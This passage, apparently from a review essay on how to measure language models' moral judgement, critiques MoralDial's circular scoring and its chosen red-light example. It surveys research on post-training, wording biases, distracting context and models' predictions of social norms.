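*The Moral Integrity Corpus* supplied both the moral conversations and the labels used to train the classifier. The safety rules come from the same two collections as the moral model's training data. Sun and colleagues kept the test questions out of the training data, but 12% of the test rules appeared in it.

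The scoring is partly circular because the moral model learned to write replies like the revised answers in the corpus, and the classifier learned to recognise agreement from the same corpus. The model could score higher by picking up the workers' style and favourite rules, even if people outside the project saw no improvement. If the workers shared a blind spot, the model and the classifier could both have learned it, and the score would not reveal it.

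The explanation score is probably affected most by answer format. When asked why, the moral model gives a one-sentence rule, which is the kind of text the classifier is meant to score. The original DialoGPT wasn't trained to do this and may reply with something that isn't a rule, so part of the score's rise from −10.2 to 66.0 must come from learning the format.

Later researchers have tried to keep the tests separate from the training signal. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training in which the model rewarded its own moral arguments. The tests checked whether its verdicts on 1,267 scenarios changed when the options were reordered, whether it sided with the narrator in 1,391 everyday advice posts, and whether it could identify the morals of 709 classical fables. None of these tests needs another model as a judge.

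The tests also distinguish consistency from validity. A model that gives the same verdict in either order is consistent, but that verdict may always be the one the narrator wants to hear. The self-rewarded training made models both more decisive and more easily swayed. MoralDial's explanation score could not detect that combination, because an answer and a reason can agree even when both are wrong.

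### What people thought of the two chatbots

Human judgements partly avoid this circularity. In MoralDial's human study, crowdworkers thought of a moral topic, started a conversation the same way with the original and the moral Blenderbot, and then talked freely for at least eight turns. Sun and colleagues collected 100 conversations with each model.

The workers then rated every sentence the chatbot produced. They first decided whether it expressed a moral view. If it did, they used the corpus's five-point consensus scale to estimate how widely people would accept that view. They also marked whether the sentence made sense and whether it was specific.

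| Rating | Original Blenderbot | Moral Blenderbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences with moral content | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Acceptability of those sentences (1–5) | 3.05 | 3.55 |
| Share that made sense | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share that were specific | 0.87 | 0.88 |

These results don't depend on the classifier, and the workers were free to leave the fixed flows. The results support the claim that moral training carries over to more natural conversation without making the chatbot less sensible. The moral model's average acceptability is still modest, midway between 3 (about half of people would agree) and 4 (most people would agree).

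The acceptability averages also cover different sets of sentences, because workers rated acceptability only where they saw moral content. They saw it in 63% of the original model's sentences and 86% of the moral model's. If the additional moral sentences were truisms such as "It is good to drive safely", they would raise the moral model's average even if its other moral statements were no more acceptable than the original model's.

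Additional truisms probably explain some of the increase in average acceptability, from the original model's 3.05 to the moral model's 3.55, but not all of it. If 63 of the moral model's 86 moral sentences still averaged 3.05, the other 23 would need to average 4.92 out of 5 to produce the overall figure, so nearly all of them would have to be views that everybody accepts.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the extra moral content may mean the model has internalised morality. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot trained on moral conversations talks about morality more often, whether or not it judges better. Sun and colleagues also left out the version trained only on ordinary conversation. That version had shown almost half of Blenderbot's improvement in explanation, so it might have shown part of the improvement here too.

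### Before and after post-training

Recent studies usually compare a pretrained-only model with the assistant built from it. Outside researchers can do this only when the developer publishes both versions. OpenAI, for example, has not published the pretrained-only version of its open model GPT-OSS-20B.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tests for two biases in moral advice. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, and yes–no bias, in this paper, is a tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should report her brother for running a red light, and in a new conversation asks whether she should keep quiet about it. If the assistant answers "no" both times, its advice is contradictory.

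In their first study, 285 people and four assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against a group's benefit. In the dilemmas, the assistants favoured inaction more than people did, and they showed a yes–no bias that people did not. Both biases reappeared with everyday conflicts from Reddit.

To find out where the biases came from, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained-only model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, which others had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the pretrained-only model and Centaur showed neither. Centaur serves much the same purpose as the ordinary-conversation control in MoralDial. It also had additional training, so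 the biases don't result from just any additional training.

The result shows that training designed to make a chatbot more helpful can introduce a moral inconsistency, which a comparison based only on approval of its answers might miss. It doesn't show that the pretrained-only model gives better advice, because a model that answered almost at random would show neither bias.

### Two assistants from the same weights

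The effect also depends on how a developer post-trains the model. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same pretrained weights. Each model read 586 short scenarios and chose an option in each, once as an outside judge and once as the person in the situation. A second version of each scenario removed the pressure to do wrong.

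The measure is how much the pressure widens the gap between the probability of the wrong option when the model acts and when it judges. The gap widened by 2.8 percentage points for Meta's assistant and by 0.1 points for Tulu 3, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 95% interval for the difference between the two assistants ran from 1.7 to 3.7 points. Tulu 3 already showed no detectable effect after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, so the difference between the assistants arises early in post-training.

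The study didn't establish whether Meta's training created the effect or Ai2's training removed it. Finding out would require a reliable measurement of the pretrained-only model, which is difficult because such a model continues text instead of answering questions. A researcher can write out the scenario and options as plain text and stop just before the answer, but an assistant is designed for input in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking.

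Presenting everything as plain text can reverse a result. Reblitz-Richardson tested OLMo-3, another Ai2 model, after supervised fine-tuning. With its chat template and no pressure to do wrong, the model was 3.3 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong option when acting than when judging. In plain text, on the same 310 scenarios, it was 1.9 points less likely to do so when acting.

Comparing checkpoints (saved versions of a model) within post-training avoids this problem, because they can all use the same template. Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, slightly increased the no-pressure difference in both OLMo-3 (by 1.1 points) and Tulu 3 (by 1.7 points).

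Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) left out pretrained-only models on the grounds that a reliable evaluation requires models to follow instructions consistently. Leaving them out makes the measurements easier to trust, but it doesn't show what the models would have answered before post-training.

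### Controlling what the model learns from

Researchers can also post-train a pretrained-only model themselves, which lets them change the data while keeping everything else fixed. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this in *Value Drifts* (2025) with four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify them as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

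The two supervised fine-tuning datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, are not specifically about morality. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks. Training on WildChat raised the probability that a small Llama model would answer neutrally about immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and of a neutral answer by only 0.01. Ordinary training data can therefore shift a model's stated views considerably, which is a good reason to include a control like MoralDial's.

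Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation usually changes these views little, because the preferred and rejected replies in common datasets tend to express similar values. But some of the changes they report are larger than this suggests, such as a 0.27 rise in support for action on climate change under one method, SIMPO.

Care for others is the moral foundation behind 36.9% of the answers in MoralDial's training data, more than any other foundation. Sun and colleagues found that the moral Blenderbot also leaned towards care in its answers. They suspected that it had learned this from the data but didn't test this by changing the mix of foundations.

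In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test with survey opinions. They chose questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They trained three pretrained-only models on 11 mixtures of answers, ranging from entirely one group's to entirely the other's. The models exaggerated the imbalance in the mixture. If 70% of the training answers matched one group, then when the same questions were reworded, that group's share of the model's answers that matched either group was more than 70%. On questions not covered in training, the models moved in the same direction but less far.

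Whether more training can undo such a preference depends on the method. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of a Llama model that ranged from always agreeing with Republicans to almost always agreeing with Democrats. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to the middle. A common form of preference optimisation on a balanced mixture left them close to where they started. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers closely matched the training mixture instead of exaggerating it.

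Both studies measure opinions on public questions, where people disagree far more than they do about running a red light. Applying their results to verdicts on everyday violations is an extrapolation, but the method would transfer easily. A researcher could vary the share of training answers that excuse a traffic offence and see whether the model becomes more lenient than its training data.

### What is already there before post-training

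A pretrained-only model may contain moral distinctions that it doesn't express reliably in answers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for such distinctions in the internal activity of seven pretrained-only models and the seven assistants built from them. They recorded each model's activity as it processed short stories about one moral foundation, such as care, and subtracted its average activity for other stories. This gave a direction in the model's internal space that should correspond to that foundation. They then checked, for example, whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about care lay further along the care direction than other posts.

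The pretrained-only models already separated the moral foundations in a way that matched people's labels, and post-training changed only parts of this pattern. The method doesn't require a verdict from the model, so it avoids the problems with question formats. But it measures something narrower than moral judgement, because a model can represent that a post is about harm without representing whether the harm was justified.

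Post-training can also make a model worse at predicting what people will say. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The post-trained models predicted the responses slightly worse than their pretrained-only versions, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. The difference grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

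These figures pool experiments on moral judgement with many other kinds, so they don't show how large the effect is for moral questions. But they are relevant to the difference between "Is it wrong to run this light?" and "Do people around here think it is wrong?", because post-training might improve a model's answer to the first question while making it a poorer guide to the second. Binz and colleagues considered whether assistants might only seem worse because their answers vary less than people's do. If so, an assistant's most likely answer should match people's choices as often as the base model's does, but it matched them less often.

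## What can one conversation about a red light show?

To illustrate the effect of moral training, Sun and colleagues printed two conversations from their human study, one with the original Blenderbot and one with the morally trained version. A crowdworker opened both by asking about "jumping a red light". Both models were also asked what they would do if a taxi driver ignored the traffic rules.

According to Sun and colleagues, the original model did not properly understand what jumping a red light was. The moral model called it wrong, giving the reason that "it is good to drive safely". It also gave a more reasonable answer about the taxi driver. It connected the traffic violation with the police, which Sun and colleagues think "embodies morality".

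In a few turns, the moral model seems to judge the act, explain its judgment and predict enforcement. But the original model may have failed because it didn't recognize the phrase "jump a red light", since Americans usually say "run". It might still judge driving through a red signal to be wrong if the question were worded differently. Moral training could have helped just by showing the model more sentences about red lights.

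The taxi question isn't an independent second test either. Each chatbot answers it with its own earlier replies still in the conversation, so a confused early reply can make later ones worse. Asking about the taxi driver in a fresh conversation would remove that problem.

### Under the influence of red lights

The moral model's muddled advice against driving "under the influence of red lights" makes a far less flattering example on the same topic.

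Sun and colleagues give no safety score for this reply, but the scoring could easily miss the problem because of how the program finds the rules. The program turns the reply into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and picks the rules with the nearest vectors. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, so a reply that mixes two offences is close to the rules about each, and a sentence that disapproves of bad driving in general terms is close to all of them.

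No step in this procedure checks whether the reply makes sense. The rules are about conduct, so a meaningless sentence doesn't violate any of them.

Crowdworkers in the human study judged that only 75% of each model's sentences made sense. If the senseless sentences occur at random, only about a third (0.75⁴) of conversations with four one-sentence chatbot replies would make sense throughout. A case study that reads well throughout is therefore probably better than the typical conversation.

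### What the mention of the police means

Traffic offences and the police often appear together in news reports, driving manuals and crime fiction. A model trained to predict words will therefore tend to mention one when the other comes up, whether or not it can work out what the police would do in a given case. Understanding traffic enforcement includes this association, but it also involves knowing who can detect a violation, who has the authority to respond, and how likely they are to do so.

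Connecting a red-light violation with the police doesn't show that a model has moral views. A driver who stops at red lights only when she sees a patrol car understands enforcement, but she may not think running them is wrong. Calling the police on a taxi driver may also be a poor answer. It makes sense if he is drunk, but if he has rolled over one stop line, most passengers would say something to him, get out, or complain to the company.

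Follow-up questions can distinguish between the two explanations if they describe cases where the topic suggests the police but the facts don't, or where someone other than the police would respond first. The questions and replies in this table are invented.

| Follow-up question | Reply that word association favours | Reply that fits the facts |
|---|---|---|
| "A taxi driver runs a red light at 3 a.m. There is no camera and nobody sees him. Will he be fined?" | Yes, the police fine people for that. | Almost certainly not, though he still broke the law. |
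| "There is a police station beside the junction. A driver stops at the red light and waits. What do the police do?" | They fine him. | Nothing. |
| "A fire engine on an emergency call goes through a red light in front of a patrol car. What happens?" | The officers pull it over. | Usually nothing, if the traffic code exempts it. |
| "A camera photographs a car running a red light. The owner had lent it to her brother. Who hears about it first?" | The police arrest the brother. | Probably the owner, who gets a letter. |
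| "Your taxi driver keeps taking long routes to raise the fare. Whom do you contact?" | The police. | The taxi company or the licensing authority. |

A model that mentions the police every time is responding only to the topic. If a model's answers change with the facts, it can at least predict enforcement in these cases, though whether a passenger ought to report the driver is a separate question. Each question would also need several versions, because a model can answer any one correctly by luck.

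### The arithmetic of a single success

If each conversation is a test that a model either passes or fails, the model's chance of passing one chosen at random equals its success rate across all such conversations. The usual cut-off for dismissing a result as too unlikely is a probability of 5%, so one success rules out only success rates below 5%.

Comparing one conversation from each model adds some information, but the comparison is still noisy. The crowdworkers saw moral content in 86% of the moral model's sentences and 63% of the original's. Suppose, for illustration, that these were the models' success rates for whole conversations and that the two models succeed independently.

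| Result of one random pair | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both models succeed | 0.86 × 0.63 | 54% |
| Only the better model succeeds | 0.86 × 0.37 | 32% |
| Only the worse model succeeds | 0.14 × 0.63 | 9% |
| Neither succeeds | 0.14 × 0.37 | 5% |

Although the models differ by 23 percentage points, about two thirds of random pairs wouldn't show the better one ahead, and 9% would show the worse one ahead. A random pair in which only the moral model succeeds is 3.6 times as likely if the moral model has the higher rate as it would be if the rates were the other way round. That is evidence, but not much. (In practice the results wouldn't be fully independent, because both conversations start from the same opening and some topics are easier than others.)

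The red-light pair, however, was not a random draw. Sun and colleagues presented it to show how the moral model performs better, and they had 100 conversations with each model to choose from. With that many, a flattering pair is almost certain to turn up. Take two equally good models that each succeed 75% of the time. In any one pair, the chance that only the first succeeds is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%. The chance that this never happens in 100 pairs is

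(1 − 0.1875)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000001,

or about one in a billion. Even if the moral model were the worse of the two, with the rates in the table reversed, there would be a 99.99% chance of finding at least one pair in which only the moral model succeeded. A pair chosen in this way tells us almost nothing about which model is better. To be fair to Sun and colleagues, they call it a case study and rest their main comparison on average scores.

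A model's failure rate may also be higher than one might expect after a long run of successes. If a model fails at a rate *q*, it passes 100 independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. This is 5% when *q* is 0.0295, so 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. An assistant with a 3% failure rate would give about 30,000 bad answers to a million such questions.

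### Many runs of one wording

These calculations assume that each test is drawn independently from the conversations people actually have. Asking the same question 100 times doesn't meet that assumption. MoralDial's models generate replies with beam search, which here keeps the ten most probable partial replies at each step and returns the best complete one. This process isn't random, so the same words in the same context should always produce the same reply, and 100 successes would provide no more information than one.

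Most current assistants choose their words partly at random, so repeating a question can produce different answers. But repetition doesn't show how the model's judgment varies with the wording of the question. For example, a model might always condemn running a red light under 70% of possible wordings and always excuse it under the other 30%. Testing one wording 100 times would produce either 100 condemnations or none, while testing 100 randomly chosen wordings once each would produce about 70, close to the model's overall rate of 70%.

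In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found both sources of variation. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways without changing the conflict. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten versions and agreed that every one preserved it. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged who was at fault.

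When the same model judged the same text three times, its verdicts differed on 4 to 13% of conflicts, depending on the model. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range that repetition alone produces, so these models ignore many irrelevant details. Changing the point of view, by telling the story in the third person or in the first person without the forum's usual language, altered 24.3%. For 37.9% of conflicts, the verdict was stable under the small edits but not under a change in point of view, so a researcher who tried only the small edits would have called those verdicts robust.

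The instructions affected the verdicts even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied them on a subset of 1,200 texts, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by giving the model only the story. Two structured prompts led to the same verdict 67.6% of the time. When the version without instructions was included, all three verdicts matched in 35.7% of cases.

That last figure probably exaggerates how unstable ordinary verdicts are. The subset contained equal numbers of cases from four verdict categories, including "no one at fault", where verdicts changed most easily. Also, the version without instructions produced free-form advice, which another model had to sort into categories. Two people who sorted a sample of that advice agreed on the exact category only 66.1% of the time, though they agreed on whether it blamed the narrator 88.7% of the time.

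### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

A changed verdict is a fault only if the new detail is irrelevant to the case. Some of the details that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added are arguably relevant. For example, models blamed narrators more when the narrators admitted they had reacted this way before, and a sensible person might do the same.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) deliberately uses changes of this disputed kind. One variation adds vivid descriptions of suffering that breaking a rule would relieve, and another changes how close the people are to each other. If a driver runs a red light to get a bleeding passenger to hospital, the passenger's condition is a reason to judge the driver differently. It is less clear that the judgment should depend on whether the passenger is her son or a stranger, or on whether the narrator describes the blood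 in detail.

Other details are easier to rule out. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) builds on experiments with people, some of which suggest that pleasant smells make shoppers more helpful and that lawnmower noise makes passers-by less helpful. Its 30 short stories and 30 pictures are divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One story might describe a picnic, another a foul smell. They exclude anything as serious as a death in the family, since that could excuse someone from their usual duties.

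The study placed each story before a moral question and measured how the probability of each answer changed. The models were GPT-4.1 and three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

| Material | What the model had to do | Average change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 680 difficult dilemmas | Choose between two actions that each break a moral rule | 10.2 to 20.9 |
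| 687 easy cases | Choose between a clearly better and a clearly worse action | Up to about 30 |
| 500 everyday situations from Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdsourced judgements | Call someone's conduct good, acceptable or wrong | 5.9 to 48.5 |
| 250 conflicts from Reddit | Decide who was at fault | Up to 28.2 |

The results are most surprising in the easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. There, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that the Llama model would choose the better action by an average of 29.7 points compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, they lowered it by at most 9 points in any model. Most of the effect on Llama therefore seems to come from putting any extra text before the question, rather than from the unpleasantness.

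The story's tone mattered much more when Gemma judged other people's conduct. Unpleasant stories raised the probability of "wrong" by 48.5 points compared with no story and by 53.1 points compared with a neutral one. If the effect for running a red light were about average, mentioning a foul smell beforehand could change the verdict from lenient to harsh.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Shaw and colleagues found smaller effects in GPT-4.1 than in the small models. They did not test any newer models at that scale, so the largest figures may not apply to the assistants that most people now use. A change in probability also doesn't always change the answer. A model that goes from 95% to 65% in favour of helping the victim would still usually help.

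### Saying "no" to both questions

The question itself can influence a model's answer. Cheung and colleagues found that assistants leaned towards "no" however a dilemma was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in the scenarios based on Reddit posts, the wording shifted answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four assistants.

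The gap was even larger in questions about helping others. According to 404 Media, the assistants chose the altruistic option about half the time when it meant taking action, such as quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time either way. A researcher who had asked only the second kind of question would have thought the assistants were almost perfectly altruistic.

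In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) objected that Cheung and colleagues' test relied on only 13 paired dilemmas, and built 218 pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies in the road in pain, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version the friend waits for the driver's word, and in the second he will kill the deer unless the driver stops him. If the driver does nothing, the deer keeps suffering in the first version but dies quickly in the second, so a model that judges only by what happens to the deer should give opposite answers.

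Eight models answered "no" both times in 6.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3) of pairs. Within the same family, larger models did this less often. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 49.1% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. Gemini's low rate is a little misleading because it answered "yes" both times in another 22.7% of pairs, which is just as inconsistent.

The choice of examples can also greatly affect these figures. Lee and colleagues selected the 218 pairs from 657 by giving a language model five philosophical outlooks and keeping the cases where the outlooks led to opposite conclusions. The eight models answered "no" twice on about 30% of the selected pairs on average, compared with about 17% of a random sample from all 657. The selection makes sense for finding the bias, but the 30% figure describes contested cases rather than moral questions in general.

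Someone can answer "no" to both versions without making a mistake, if they believe on principle that causing harm is worse than allowing it, or that they have no right to interfere with the friend. And since "no" means inaction in both versions, a model that tends to say "no" would give the same answers as one that prefers inaction.

### Separating the answer from its form

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate a model's view from the form of its answer, using 20 dilemmas, ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and 1.35 million trials. The method begins with two opposite questions about the same act, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model supports the act when support means answering "yes", and *p*₋ the probability that it supports the act when support means answering "no". Then

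*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 and *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋,

where *z* estimates the model's view, from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), and *b* measures the pull of the word "yes" (or of "no", if it is negative).

In an invented example, a driver runs a red light to get an injured passenger to hospital. A model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 20% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. So *b* is −0.7, a strong tendency to answer "no", and *z* is 0.1, close to neutral. Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model condemns the driver, while someone who asked only the second would conclude that it sides with her.

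The order of the options can produce the same pattern, so Huang also swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes". With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total pull of −0.91, with −0.70 from the word "no" and −0.21 from the position of the options. The total pull was considerably weaker when the model reasoned before answering.

GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased (−0.08) in the ordinary yes/no test. When the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", with their order and meaning balanced, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. Swapping the questions and the order of the options would not have revealed this bias.

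In another test, the models stated a decision in their own words, with no "yes", "no" or letters to choose from. Other models classified 23,035 of these replies and found that the tested model committed to one course of action in 97.5% of them. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. The decisions also had a median correlation of 0.87 with the tested models' numerical ratings of the same courses of action. This counts in favour of MoralDial's open conversations, which don't force a chatbot to choose between two words, although a single free reply still shows how a model responds to only one wording.

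Huang also found that the biases were largest in dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and disappeared where it strongly favoured one answer. A model's verdict on a commuter who runs a red light at noon will probably change less often when the question is reworded than its verdict on a driver who does so at an empty junction at 3 a.m. This may be why demonstrations that use obvious violations look so convincing.

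The philosophers Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that recent empirical claims of poor moral reasoning are overstated, and they name Cheung and colleagues and Shaw and colleagues among the sceptics. Zhu and Lazar's own evidence concerns whether models can identify the relevant considerations, which a model might do well even if the wording of a question sways its verdict.

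### What examples do well

A single example can disprove a general claim or show that something is possible. The reply about driving under the influence of red lights disproves the claim that the moral Blenderbot always understands the offences it condemns. If Sun and colleagues' description is accurate, a chatbot with 365 million parameters can produce a verdict, a reason and a mention of the police in one conversation.

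Examples also reveal kinds of failure that can't be seen in an average. A safety score of 12.5 doesn't show that the model sometimes blends two offences into one, but a researcher who sees this happen once can look for similar blends and count them. Finding failures takes fewer conversations than ruling them out. If a failure occurs in 10% of conversations, 29 random ones are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

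Shaw and colleagues read the reasoning that Qwen3-4B wrote before answering and found that it considered whether an earlier experience with a messy roommate had left the user in a bad mood. The model may have gone wrong by predicting what an irritated person would do instead of judging what anyone should do. Researchers could test this by asking both questions explicitly and checking whether the unpleasant stories affect only the prediction.

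Rewording the question would test whether the original Blenderbot only misunderstood the idiom. If so, it should do better when asked about "driving through a red light", and the moral model's advantage should shrink. If the advantage stays the same over many such wordings, vocabulary is a poor explanation for it.

An example can show typical behaviour only if the researcher decides how to choose it before reading the results. Sun and colleagues had 100 pairs of conversations, so they could have printed three random pairs, and perhaps the moral model's worst conversation, beside the pair they picked.

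## How well do today's models judge norm violations?

Measuring how well a model judges violations in general takes hundreds of cases and a standard for comparison. Most recent studies use people's ratings as the standard. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 555 Americans. The models predicted the average rating of everyday behaviour better than almost everyone in the sample.

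### Predicting the average rating

Strimling and colleagues paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The study also had 555 participants, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers instead asked each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario, and to estimate the average rating. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its answers.

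Take reading in church. Participants gave it 6.43 on average and GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73, an error of 3.70. A participant who rated it 8 would have an error of only 1.57 and would beat the model on this scenario. The overall measure is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/n) Σ |estimateᵢ − averageᵢ|,

which averages these errors over the *n* scenarios that a model predicted or a person rated. Lower is better.

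| Model | Error | Error, rounded to whole numbers | People it beat | People it beat, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

People could answer only in whole numbers, so the rounded figures make the fairer comparison. With rounding, GPT-4.5 beats 553 of the 555 participants rather than all of them. GPT-5 was the best at tracking differences between scenarios. It accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5, even though its own ratings were further off.

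The models tended to misjudge the same scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated reading in church too low, by 4.08 and 1.51 points, although GPT-5 rated it 1.62 points too high. Strimling and colleagues speculate that participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as something a person does instead of attending to the service. All four models rated mumbling at the movies below 2, while people rated it 4.00. The researchers speculate that the models responded to mumbling's general bad reputation and did not account for it being the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

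The models' errors were correlated, with coefficients of 0.29 to 0.60 between pairs of models. Sampling noise in the survey averages causes a little of this correlation, because it enters every model's error, but it is too small to explain most of it. Getting the same answer from a second model is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### Forecasts and opinions

An obvious objection is that the models forecast an average while the people gave their own ratings. Suppose half the participants rate dancing on a bus 2 and the other half rate it 6. The average is 4, so a model that answers 4 has no error, while every participant is off by two points, even one who knows exactly how opinion is split.

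Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness mostly reflects what the rater thinks the shared standard is, so people and models were estimating the same thing. They cite research on how people infer others' attitudes when making social judgements. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since participants rated what is appropriate, not what they enjoy. But even if everyone is estimating the same standard, one person's estimate will be noisier than an average of five answers from a system trained on an enormous number of people's writing. *From Fallback to Frontline* gives a similar explanation for models' advantage at estimating a group's opinion, attributing it to their low variance rather than any lived experience. Strimling and colleagues accept that future research could give people the prediction task too. Their experiment shows that a model's forecast is a better guide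 to average American opinion than a single American's rating, but not that models would still do better if people were also trying to forecast that average.

Forecasting opinion is also different from judging a case, because a town that tolerates drivers who roll through red lights at night may be wrong to do so. An average can hide disagreement too. If half the town rates a driver who does this 1 and half rates her 9, a model that answers 5 forecasts the average perfectly but matches no one's rating.

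Models have had trouble reproducing that kind of spread. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that simple changes to the prompt reduce the problem. Their data included 144 moral scenarios rated by a representative US sample.

Models mostly agree with one another when they judge simple cases themselves. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tested 21 models on cases where one person helped another or refused to, and asked whether the first person now deserved a good or a bad reputation. If the person in need had a good reputation, every model except the old Llama 2 7B approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. Running a red light at noon for no reason is probably a similarly easy case.

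### What people consider when a driver runs a light

A scenario such as "read in church" names a behaviour and a place. It leaves out who the person is, why they did it and what happened next, all of which can affect how people judge a driver.

North Carolina State University's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the 'Trolley Problem'* describes an experiment its researchers designed to separate these influences. In the story they use, a parent driving a child to school reaches a traffic light. Three details vary independently, each with two options, so the story has eight versions.

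| Detail | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | A caring parent | An abusive parent |
| The deed | Brakes at a yellow light | Runs a red light |
| The outcome | The child gets to school on time | The car is in an accident |

Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, gave 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy a milder written version of this story, in which the bad driver speeds up at the yellow light to beat the red. The philosophers rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 to 10. All three details affected the ratings. Philosophers who leaned towards duty, consequences or virtue didn't differ in how they weighed the details, although the researchers had expected a difference.

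A larger follow-up, *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), found somewhat different results. It tested 457 professional ethicists and a separate group of lay people, using written stories, video clips and immersive simulations. The driver's character had a strong effect throughout. Obeying the rule and avoiding a collision had less robust effects, which depended partly on whether participants read the story or watched it.

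It is odd that character matters so much. The 2025 survey asked about "what the man did in the situation", and whether he abuses his child has no bearing on whether he should have stopped at the light. Some of the effect may come from dislike of the man influencing the rating of his driving. The outcome is also partly luck, since two drivers can take the same risk and only one of them crash.

Neither study tested language models, but the results complicate any test that scores a model by its agreement with people. A model that matched these participants perfectly would judge the same manoeuvre more harshly when an abusive parent performed it. It would predict human judgement accurately but arguably misjudge the driving. The eight versions would make a good test for a model because they would show which details affect its verdict. A researcher could then ask separately which details should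 affect it.

### The wording of a rule and its purpose

A driver who runs a red light on an empty road breaks the wording of the rule but does little to undermine its purpose, which is to prevent collisions. A driver can also obey the signal and still endanger someone, for example by setting off the moment the light turns green while an elderly man is still crossing.

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tested how people and models handle such conflicts. In one of its stories, a restaurant bans dogs because unruly pets disturb the customers.

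| | Purpose defeated | Purpose respected |
|---|---|---|
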